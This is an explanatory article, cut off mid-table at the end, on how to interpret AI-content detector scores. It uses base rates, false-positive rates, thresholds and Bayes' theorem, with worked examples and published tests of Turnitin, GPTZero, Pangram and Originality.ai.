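# Base Rates and Error Costs in Detecting AI-Generated Content

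## What detectors report and how their errors are counted

AI content detection means judging whether a text, image, recording or video came from a generative AI system or from a person. Gillham's *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* (2026) dates the first text detector from his company, Originality.ai, to November 2022, three days before ChatGPT came out. The company aims its product at marketers and writers. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, followed in 2023, and its AI check processed 38 million submissions in six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). GPTZero also serves classrooms. Pangram grew from 2,700 monthly users in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Some magazine editors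 and conference organisers now run submissions through these tools too.

Three kinds of evidence can connect an item to an AI system. A classifier examines only the finished item. Some classifiers use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI prose tends to be more predictable than human prose, and others learn the difference from large collections of human and AI samples. A watermark check tests for a hidden statistical pattern that some generators add to their output, so it can't detect output from other generators. Provenance metadata is a record of how a file was made and edited, attached to the file and often cryptographically signed. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a valid signature does not establish that the record is true or complete. Teachers can usually use only a classifier on an essay pasted into a submission box, because it arrives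 without a record or a watermark they can check.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a classifier. AI wrote 200 of them and students wrote the other 800, though the staff do not know this. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 8 | 792 | 800 |
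| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

A detector flags an essay when it classifies it as AI-generated, and each flag counts as a positive result. The base rate is the share of all essays that are AI-generated. If 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated, the base rate is 20%. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated essays that the detector flags. If it flags 180 of the 200, its sensitivity is 90%, and the other 20 are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags. If it flags 8 of the 800, its false-positive rate is 1%.

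Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both calculated across the table's rows, starting from essays whose origin is known. A teacher with a flagged essay needs the share of flags that are wrong, which comes from the first column and is 8 of 188, or a little over 4%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with this share, even in official guidance. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* took Turnitin's 1% false-positive rate to mean that about 1 in every 100 claims of AI use would be false. In the table above, the false-positive rate is exactly 1%, but the share of wrong flags is over four times that. By Bayes' theorem, that share would be higher if fewer students had used AI.

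An error rate should also specify what is being counted, such as documents or sentences. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, writing as Turnitin's chief product officer, gives a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, but only those in which the tool finds at least 20% AI writing. THE Journal reported that the tool's rate for single sentences was around 4%. Turnitin found more of these sentence-level errors in documents that mix human and AI writing, particularly at the transitions between the two.

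### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers do not produce a flag directly. They produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the tool flags the item. The maker or the user can move it. Here are the same 1,000 invented essays at four settings:

| Threshold | Human essays flagged (of 800) | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged (of 200) | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
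| 0.25 | 80 | 10% | 196 | 98% | 91.6% |
| 0.50 | 32 | 4% | 190 | 95% | 95.8% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1% | 180 | 90% | 97.2% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.25% | 160 | 80% | 95.8% |

Raising the threshold spares human writers and lets more AI essays through. The detector itself is the same in every row.

The trade-off exists because some texts could have come from either source. Schnell calculates the lowest possible average error for an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely a human and an AI are to produce each possible text, when half the texts are human and half are AI. The detector does best by picking the source more likely to produce the given text, and it errs whenever the text came from the other source. Its average error is then ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance between the sources, is 0 if they are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 if no text could come from both.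 Better engineering can bring a real detector's error closer to this minimum but not below it. Different evidence can lower the minimum, such as a longer text or a watermark, which changes what the AI produces.

Real detectors show the same trade-off in milder form. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The 2020 essays served as a negative control because they predate ChatGPT and are known to be human-written, so every flag on them is a false positive. When only high-confidence "AI" verdicts were counted, GPTZero flagged 0.1% of the 2020 essays and 29.4% of the 2025 essays. When "AI" verdicts at any confidence were counted, it flagged 0.3% and 32.6%. The 2025 figures don't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of those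 applicants used AI.

Accuracy, the last column of the threshold table, is the share of all essays that the detector gets right. Vendors often advertise it, but it is nearly useless on its own. The settings 0.50 and 0.95 both score 95.8%, with 42 errors each, but 32 of the errors at 0.50 affect students who wrote their own essays, compared with 2 at 0.95. A detector that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on these essays.

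Published accuracy figures can also hide which kind of error a detector makes. Gillham reports that Originality.ai's new model was 87.67% accurate on 300 samples of computer code. It classified all 150 human samples correctly but caught only 113 of the 150 AI samples, so all 37 errors were misses. Accuracy also depends on the mix of human and AI text in the test sample. On a large sample from RAID, a public benchmark, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, report 99.26% accuracy, a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 0.93%. Those three figures are consistent only if roughly four-fifths of the sample was AI text. With an even split, the same error rates would have given 99.53% accuracy.

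### What "98% AI-generated" can mean

The meaning of the percentage a detector shows varies by company. It is usually not the probability that AI wrote the essay, though it looks like one.

GPTZero's percentage is the model's confidence in its verdict on the entire text. "100% AI" means that the model is confident that AI wrote the whole document, and GPTZero warns users not to read the figure as a share of sentences. Early detectors had only two answers, human or AI, so a score of 50% could mean either that the two were equally likely or that AI had written half the text. Adam's *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* gives this ambiguity as a reason for GPTZero's third class, "mixed". A high-confidence verdict can still be wrong. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through detectors, and one reported 98.7% confidence that a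 passage was machine-generated. A likely cause, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), is that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, and many detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI.

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines its percentage as the share of "qualifying" prose, meaning sentences in paragraphs, that is flagged as AI-written. Poems, scripts, code, bullet points and tables do not qualify, so a score of 98% on a document full of tables describes only part of the document. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19% because its own tests found more false positives in that range. Pangram's score is also a share of the text. According to Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a 30% score on a ten-page paper likely means that about three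 pages look AI-written.

Originality.ai changed the meaning of its score in 2026. In July, its help page *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* described a score of 90% as a confidence signal and said it did not mean that AI wrote 90% of the words. With version 5.0, released that autumn, the score became the percentage of AI in the text, so scores from before and after the release measure different things.

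Even when a detector reports the share of a text that is AI-generated, the result depends on how the software divides the text. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used Pangram in 2026 to check submissions to its track for position papers. By default, the software divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, gives each window a probability of containing AI text, and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75 (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper's score is the percentage of flagged windows. A window with some human sentences can therefore count as wholly AI, and a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. The organisers then tried smaller windows on ten papers they had generated with ChatGPT. The average score was 100% with default windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 61.8% with windows of about 50. When they rescored the same real submissions with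 100-word windows instead of the default, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

A score can also be meant as a probability. GPTZero tells developers in *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* that 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents. Statisticians call a score with this property calibrated. The property holds for a particular mix of human and AI texts, so "similar documents" must include a similar mix. If a detector calibrated on a half-and-half collection scores an essay at 98%, the same evidence would support a probability of about 33% in a class where AI wrote only 1 essay in 100. Schnell makes the general point that a percentage sign does not show what mix the makers assumed.

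### Resemblance, origin and misconduct

Even a sound score that the teacher reads correctly shows only whether the text resembles AI output. The teacher needs a further inference to conclude that AI produced the text, and another to conclude that the student broke a rule. Schnell treats each inference as needing its own evidence.

To judge whether text that resembles AI output came from an AI, the teacher needs the detector's error rates on this kind of writing and some idea of the base rate. To judge misconduct, she also needs to know what the rules allowed and what the student did, and the essay shows neither. A student who ran a draft through a permitted grammar tool may be correctly flagged for AI use without having broken any rule. Another might take a forbidden outline from a chatbot, write every sentence alone and not be flagged. A watermark match is more direct evidence of origin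 than a classifier's score, but it doesn't show whether the student broke the rules either. Turnitin itself tells instructors not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero gives similar advice.

### Mixed text

A lot of current writing doesn't fit neatly into either row of the two-by-two table, because a person and AI both worked on it. A person may draft and have AI correct the grammar, AI may draft and a person rewrite, or the two may take turns. Someone has to define "AI-generated" before anyone can count errors on such mixed text. For example, if 40% of an essay's words came from a chatbot, flagging it is a false positive when the label requires at least half the words to be AI-generated, but correct when it requires only a tenth.

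Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how detectors' error rates change with the definition of AI text. They collected 362 texts, most of them mixing human and AI writing, from 99 people using an editor that logged every edit, prompt and AI contribution. They then scored detectors on these texts under several definitions. When a document counted as AI if at least half of it came from a model, GPTZero's false-positive rate was 11.5% and Pangram's was 15.5%. Applying the same rule to each sentence raised the rates to 18.1% and 33.5%. Under a rule modelled on university policies, which allows AI sentences if the writer asked only for language polishing, the rates were 54.3% and 60.1%. The detectors had no access to the writers' prompts, so they flagged polished sentences that the policy allowed.

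Quoting these figures as error rates on unaided human writing would be unfair, because many of the "human" items contained AI words. Dycke and colleagues also counted every verdict other than "human" as a flag and treated GPTZero's abstentions as errors. The figures show that a false-positive rate for mixed text means little without a definition of what counts as a false positive.

Vendors' comparisons deserve the same suspicion. Originality.ai tested detectors on 1,000 documents in which AI had supplied between 10% and 80% of the characters. Gillham reports that Originality.ai's best model labelled 90.1% of them "mixed", while Pangram 4 labelled 77.6% "human". Originality.ai's own product uses that range to define "mixed", so a rival with different cut-offs would score worse for that reason alone, though the result may well also reflect a real weakness in Pangram.

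Pangram has made errors on other mixed documents, too. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes testing Pangram on a published article that openly quotes long passages from ChatGPT. Pangram rated the whole article 93% human and classed segments containing some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In other trials, unchanged sentences switched category when the text around them changed. These few trials do not establish an error rate, but they are a reason to be wary of sentence-by-sentence highlighting.

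Whoever uses a detector therefore has to decide whether "mixed" counts as a flag. When "mixed" verdicts at any level of confidence were counted in the admissions essays, GPTZero's false-positive rate on the 2020 essays was 1.4%, and it flagged 53.7% of the 2025 essays, compared with 29.4% under the strictest reading. If the 2020 error rates still held, mistakes about wholly human essays would explain only about one percentage point of that increase, and most of the extra flags would be for essays with some AI text. Those flags would be correct in the programme that Isley and colleagues studied, which had banned generative AI outright. At a journal that allows AI copy-editing, many of the same flags could be for work by authors who had followed the rules.

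## From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

A detector's positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are AI-generated. It depends on the base rate of AI-generated text among the items being checked, as well as on the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so no vendor can give a single value that applies in every setting.

### Counting essays

Schnell gives the example of an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human-written ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-generated. It flags 95 of the 100 AI-generated essays and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If half of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the same detector makes 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right.

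The detector has the same error rates in both cases. But at a base rate of 1%, there are 99 human essays for every AI essay, so wrongly flagging 5% of the human essays produces far more flags than correctly flagging 95% of the AI ones.

The general formula follows from the same count. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share b × s of all essays, and false flags make up a share (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

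positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Published error rates are probabilities of the evidence given a hypothesis. Bayes' theorem converts them into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which here is the chance that a flag is right.

Confusing the two is common enough in court to have a name, the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of blood from a crime scene that matches the defendant's, where an unrelated person would have a 5% chance of matching. If the other evidence made it only 1% likely that the blood was the defendant's, the match raises that to about 17%. Someone committing the fallacy would subtract the 5% from 100% and put it at 95%. The University of Liverpool made the same mistake with Turnitin's 1% rate, and Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Heads we win, tails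 you lose* (2026), regard it as widespread in education. Turnitin encouraged the mistake in its 2023 publicity. In *The Paradox of the False Positive*, Bruff quotes the company's assurance that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is", which is a claim about flagged work, although the 1% rate that Turnitin reported for the tool applies to human work.

### The same sum in odds

The calculation is easier in odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that an essay is AI-generated, before anyone tests it. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and the rule is

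odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × prior odds

For Schnell's detector, the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, which is a probability of 19/118, or 16%. Even prior odds become 19 to 1, or 95%. Doctors learn the same method for patients. In *Likelihood ratios*, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) show ophthalmologists how to convert the probability before a test to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

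The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which the detector contributes, from the prior odds, which its user has to supply. It also shows why the false-positive rate matters so much. Raising a detector's sensitivity from 50% to 100% only doubles its likelihood ratio, while cutting its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the ratio by 100.

Now take a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so that its likelihood ratio is 90, and run it on 10,000 essays at four base rates:

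| Base rate | AI essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 70 | 97.5% |

The share of flags that are right rises most at low base rates. It nearly doubles as the base rate goes from 1% to 10%, then rises by less than seven percentage points between 10% and 30%.

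With a lower false-positive rate, the same problem appears only when AI-generated text is rarer. Masrour and colleagues report a rate of 0.01% for Pangram on a public benchmark. At that rate and a base rate of 1%, the detector would make about one false flag alongside the same 90 correct ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that share would fall to 47%, almost the same as for the detector with the higher false-positive rate at a base rate of 1%. Bruff quotes a rule of thumb from Cory Doctorow's novel *Little Brother* that a test's accuracy has to match the rarity of what it is meant to detect.

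Even in the table's top row, the flag is useful evidence. It raises the chance of AI from 0.01% to 0.9%, a ninetyfold increase, and a second, independent piece of evidence could build on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term "defence attorney's fallacy" for the mistake of dismissing such evidence as worthless. In its example, a lawyer argues that a match means almost nothing because 5% of people would match by chance, which is 500 people in a town of 10,000. But if investigators have already narrowed the suspects to 100, the same match makes the defendant about 17% likely to be the source.

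Using one likelihood ratio for every flag also oversimplifies. Parikh and colleagues point out that a test with a single cut-off ignores gradations of disease, and detector scores have gradations too. In the invented threshold table above, 180 of 200 AI essays and 8 of 800 human essays scored over 0.75. Of these, 160 AI essays and 2 human essays scored over 0.95, which gives scores in that range a likelihood ratio of 320. The other 20 AI essays and 6 human essays scored between 0.75 and 0.95, where the ratio is about 13. A teacher who sees only the word "flagged" would apply the overall ratio of 90 to both groups.

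### The break-even base rate

At some base rate, exactly half the flags are wrong. There the correct flags equal the false ones, so b × s = (1 − b) × f. Solving for b gives

break-even base rate = f / (f + s)

A flag is more likely right than wrong when the share of AI-generated texts among those checked is above the break-even rate. For the detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the break-even rate is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. For Schnell's detector it is 5%. With 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it is about 1 in 9,000.

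Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means they must show that misconduct is more likely than not. To judge whether a flag meets that standard, a university has to know whether AI wrote more than 1.1% of its essays and whether the detector's error rates hold for its students. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector score can't meet the standard, because nobody knows the base rate in a real cohort and so nobody can calculate the chance that a flag is right. Their premise is fair, but a university doesn't need to know whether the share is 5% or 50%, since both are above 1.1%.

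Survey figures make a share above 1.1% plausible but don't prove it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. 94% had used generative AI for assessed work in some way, 25% had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12% had put AI text directly into their work. If the sensitivity in the formula comes from tests on unedited AI text, 12% is the relevant figure. Using 94% would mix two definitions of AI use and make nearly every flag look right.

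Even the 12% is the share of students who had ever done this, whereas the base rate is the share of essays written by AI. Suppose each student submits 24 assessments a year, as in an example from Jisc (2025), a UK body that advises universities and colleges on technology. If each of the 12% did this once that year, AI would have written 0.5% of the work, which is below the break-even rate, and only 31% of flags would be right. If they did it in a quarter of their assessments, the base rate would be 3% and about 74% of flags would be right.

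A university can also estimate the largest share of flags that could be wrong from the share of essays its detector flags, which it can observe. False flags can't exceed the false-positive rate times the total number of essays. So if a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 10% of a large batch, at most about a tenth of those flags are wrong, whatever the base rate is. In a small group, such as a class of 30, the share of wrong flags can exceed this limit by chance.

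These calculations assume a 1% false-positive rate, and Bassett and colleagues have a stronger argument when they question that figure. They note that Turnitin tested its detector on papers from before 2019, and that students who now read a lot of AI prose may have started to write like it. If the true false-positive rate in some class were 5%, the break-even base rate would rise to 5.3%. If the detector then flagged 10% of the essays in that class, up to half the flags could be wrong.

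"More likely than not" is also a low standard when a flag can lead to punishment. For 95% of flags from the detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 to be right, the base rate must be about 17%. For 99%, it must be about 52%. The percentage a university should demand depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a miss.

### Innocent people who are flagged, and flagged people who are innocent

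Public arguments about detectors often confuse the share of flagged people who are innocent with the share of innocent people the detector flags. The base rate affects only the first.

As the share of AI essays rises from 1% to 30% in the table, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 52% to 2.5%. The chance that the detector flags an honest student's essay is 1% in both rows. The number of false flags drops from 99 to 70 only because there are fewer honest essays to flag.

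So a university may be right that nearly all its flags are correct, even though an honest student is as likely to be flagged as before. A high base rate also makes it harder for her to be believed if she is flagged, because 97.5% of the other flagged students did use AI.

Vanderbilt University (2023) gave the best-known estimate of false flags in explaining why it was switching off Turnitin's AI detector. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. It estimated that, at Turnitin's 1% false-positive rate, the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as AI-written if it had existed then.

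Only human-written papers can receive false flags, so multiplying 1% by all 75,000 papers assumes that people wrote every one. That is nearly true for 2022, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November. If Turnitin's rate is accurate, 750 is a reasonable estimate of the false flags among that year's papers. The estimate would be too high for later years, but not extremely so. It would fall to 600 if AI had written 20% of the papers, and to 375 if it had written half.

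A bigger limitation is that the estimate of 750 false flags leaves out the correct flags, so it doesn't show what share of all flags are wrong. If sensitivity is again 90% and AI wrote 1% of the 75,000 papers, there would be about 740 false flags and 675 correct ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 20%, there would be 600 false flags and 13,500 correct ones, so about 4% would be wrong.

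Turnitin's early data allow a rough check. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), 3.5% of the first 38 million submissions scored at least 80% AI. The same share of 75,000 papers would be about 2,600 flags. If these included all 750 false flags, about 29% would be wrong. Turnitin also reports lower scores, so the total number of flags would be higher and the share that are wrong would be lower. An error rate of 29% would be alarming if each flag led to a hearing, but it is an upper limit, and it assumes that Vanderbilt's papers resemble the other submissions.

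Other institutions have repeated this calculation on a larger scale. Northern Illinois University multiplies 22.35 million essays by American first-year students by 1% to get 223,500 false flags, and states its assumption that humans wrote all of the essays. Jisc applies 1% to the 480,000 assessments of an imaginary university with 20,000 students and gets about 4,800. These figures are reasonable upper limits on how many false flags would need investigating, but they don't show what share of all flags are wrong.

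Vanderbilt's number is also described slightly inaccurately in Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, which says it implied about 750 pieces of real student work "wrongly branded as AI". No detector had flagged any of them, because students handed in all the papers before Turnitin launched the feature in April 2023.

### Which base rate applies to one student

For a single essay there is no uniquely correct base rate. The essay belongs to many groups at once, such as the essays for one course, those from a whole year's cohort and those by one student, and AI use differs between them. Philosophers of probability call the choice between such groups the reference-class problem. With a likelihood ratio of 90 and invented base rates, the choice can decide the case:

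| Group that supplies the base rate | Base rate | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home essays in this course | 30% | 97.5% |
| All essays by this year's cohort | 5% | 83% |
| Essays by students whose supervised writing is just as good | 0.5% | 31% |

The narrowest group usually seems the most relevant, but it has the fewest cases to count. For one student with a known record, there may be no frequency to use, only a teacher's judgment of how likely the student was to use AI. That judgment is still worth making, but it should rest on evidence the detector hasn't used, such as the student's supervised work or a conversation about the essay's argument. If a teacher sets high prior odds because the prose sounds like a chatbot, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of a detector that reacts to the same prose, she counts the same evidence twice.

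Some groupings would be informative but unfair. In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) cite a survey of 14,086 Australian students, which found that contract cheating (getting someone else to do the work) was associated with speaking a language other than English at home. They warn that a procedure built on such patterns can end up treating a student's characteristic as something the student did.

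In one course at Brown University, almost the whole class came under suspicion. In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then gave a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the exam, and the other 59 averaged about 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

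Topaz and Bahl compared the midterm and final scores of each student who finished. The correlation was 0.06, but their models of a class without cheating predicted roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Either midterm answers that weren't the students' own or a final that tested largely different material would explain this. The scores can't show which students used AI, if any did.

Suppose Serrano's figure is right anyway. Fifty out of 86 is 58%, so each student is more likely than not to have cheated, before anyone looks at an individual paper. A panel that acted on this alone would convict all 86, including as many as 36 who had done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running debate about cases like this, where the probability of guilt is high but a verdict still seems unwarranted because the evidence is purely statistical. A course's base rate can make a flag much more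 credible, but it is the same for every student, so a panel needs evidence about a student's own work to single that student out.

### What a clean result is worth

A detector that doesn't flag an essay has also produced evidence, and the same method applies. The chance that an unflagged essay is AI-generated is

b × (1 − s) / (b × (1 − s) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − s)/(1 − f). *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* gives this formula for medical tests. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence that a person wrote the text. For 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio is about 0.1, so a clean result cuts the odds that the text is AI-generated to about a tenth of their previous value.

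Sensitivity matters most here, and it can drop sharply when someone rewrites AI text to hide its origin. Jisc's review includes figures from Kar and colleagues (2024), in whose tests GPTZero caught 97% of unmodified AI text but only 32% after evasion. Those figures describe old versions of the software, as Jisc warns. Still, they show how much a clean result can lose. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the chances that an unflagged essay is AI-generated are:

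| Base rate | After a clean result, sensitivity 90% | After a clean result, sensitivity 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% |
| 70% | 19% | 62% |

In the top row, a clean result is almost certainly correct, but the teacher learns very little from it because 99 in 100 essays were human-written to begin with. A clean result is informative only when AI use was plausible beforehand and the detector would probably have caught it.

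Even if a detector never made a false accusation, a clean result could be weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Bassett and colleagues imagine a detector that checks 50 scientific reports and flags 23, all correctly. AI also wrote 11 of the 27 reports it doesn't flag. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that AI wrote a report from 68% (34 of 50) to 41% (11 of 27). The students who used AI and weren't flagged may just be better at using it than those who were.

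AI text can be run through a "humanizer", a program that alters it to get it past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and AI rewrites of them, some of which had been humanized. It warns that students who generate their drafts can escape detection this way. The test used abstracts rather than student essays, and only one humanizer in one configuration. Results also vary between detectors. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2026 comparison of four tools on 160 documents in which one performed well even on disguised text. A clean result from that tool would be stronger evidence that a text is not AI-generated, at least for the kinds of disguise tested.

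Detector makers can also deliberately make clean results less reliable to protect honest writers. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*) that the company accepts missing some AI-written text in order to make fewer unfounded accusations. That choice is defensible, but it means that the absence of a Turnitin flag is not proof that a human wrote the text.

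Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know how many AI-written texts a detector misses. In their study of admissions essays, Isley and colleagues rely on earlier tests showing that detectors rarely miss text written entirely by AI. But the unflagged essays may well include some that applicants wrote partly with AI.

An essay that scores just below the threshold can be more likely than the average essay to be AI-written, even though the detector passes it. In the invented threshold table, 10 of the 200 AI essays and 24 of the 800 human ones scored between 0.50 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector passes all 34, but AI wrote 29% of them, compared with 20% of all the essays. A teacher who could see such a score would have slightly more reason to suspect AI than before the test. By contrast, AI wrote only 4 of the 724 essays that scored below 0.25.

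## Measuring error rates on the writing a detector will judge

A positive predictive value is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. To measure the false-positive rate, testers usually run the detector on a negative control, most often writing from before ChatGPT, and count how many texts it flags.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) found that false-positive rates on one set of academic texts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector.

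A control sample must also contain only human writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) left out some web text from before 2022 because it had AI-written summaries attached or looked like machine-translated spam. No such control exists for recent writing. When Desai and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model, on 812 new news articles that Pangram had labelled human, it flagged 0.5% of them, but nobody can say how many of those flags were wrong.

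Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its control was 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. An AI coding agent chose the authors and checked each passage against an archived copy of the original. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), including 16 of the 165 fiction passages (nearly 10%).

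### How much zero flags can show

A detector that flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags in n independent texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 495 texts, that chance is 5% when f is about 0.6%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after zero errors in n texts.

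The calculation assumes independent texts, and Epoch AI warns that its human passages aren't fully independent. A detector that misclassifies one passage by an author may misclassify others by the same author. At the extreme, if all five passages by each author got the same verdict, the test would contain only 99 independent results and the upper limit would be 3%.

These limits imply very different shares of correct flags. If a detector has 90% sensitivity and AI wrote 1% of the essays, about 99% of its flags are right at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 60% at 0.6%, and 23% at 3%. Epoch AI's counts of zero false positives are compatible with the first two rates, and with the third if the detector always gives the same verdict on passages by the same author.

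Other published zeros rest on very different amounts of text. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, the Authors Guild used ten of its own articles, and Pangram and Grammarly passed them all. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) drew 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts and also got no flags. The upper limits, treating the texts as independent except where stated, are:

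| Test | Human texts, none flagged | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, in The Decoder | 10 | 26% |
| Epoch AI, counting authors | 99 | 3% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, counting passages | 495 | 0.6% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0.03% |

To support a claimed rate of 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 human texts with none flagged. Companies can run tests that large. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041% for version 4, and eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports that the sample was a million English web texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study by outside researchers, reports a similar result on a smaller sample, with Pangram 4 flagging 2 of 20,100 control pages from the web. With samples this large, chance is a minor concern compared with whether the false-positive rate on web pages also holds for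 student essays.

### Everyday writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, built their control from 1,992 passages written before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They then had four language models write passages to match the human ones in content and length. With every detector's threshold set at 0.5, the error rates were:

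| Detector | False-positive rate | Misses, from the easiest to the hardest AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, missed very little because it flagged nearly everything, so its flags were worthless as evidence. Pangram's measured error rate was zero, but its true rate could be as high as 0.15%.

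In the 2025 test, Originality.ai made very few false flags but missed up to 37% of the AI text. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, it falsely flagged 3.8% of human passages but missed only 1 of 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. The software, the AI models and the human texts had all changed between the two tests, so any of them could explain the difference. A publisher that chose the tool in 2025 for its low false-positive rate would have had little protection against false flags if the fiction it published resembled the fiction Epoch AI tested.

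Jabarian and Imas also report rates by genre, using thresholds that best separated the human and AI texts in their own sample. This makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because a real user has to set the threshold before knowing which texts are AI-generated. Even so, the rates show the effect of length. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the human Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, but only 0.45% of the novel excerpts, which averaged 967.

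On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. It also missed 22% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that figure deserves little weight. All the miss rates for short news items are multiples of one-ninth, so there were apparently nine passages and Pangram missed two.

### Admissions essays

Isley and colleagues had a better control for anyone who judges applicants' or students' work. Their 7,462 applications all went to the same master's programme, and each included at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The prompts stayed largely the same, though one changed substantially in 2023. The essays come from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect and three after. The researchers treat the 2022 essays as human too, because that year's deadline fell on 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's release.

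They ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on the essays, which flagged these shares:

| Verdicts counted as flags | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
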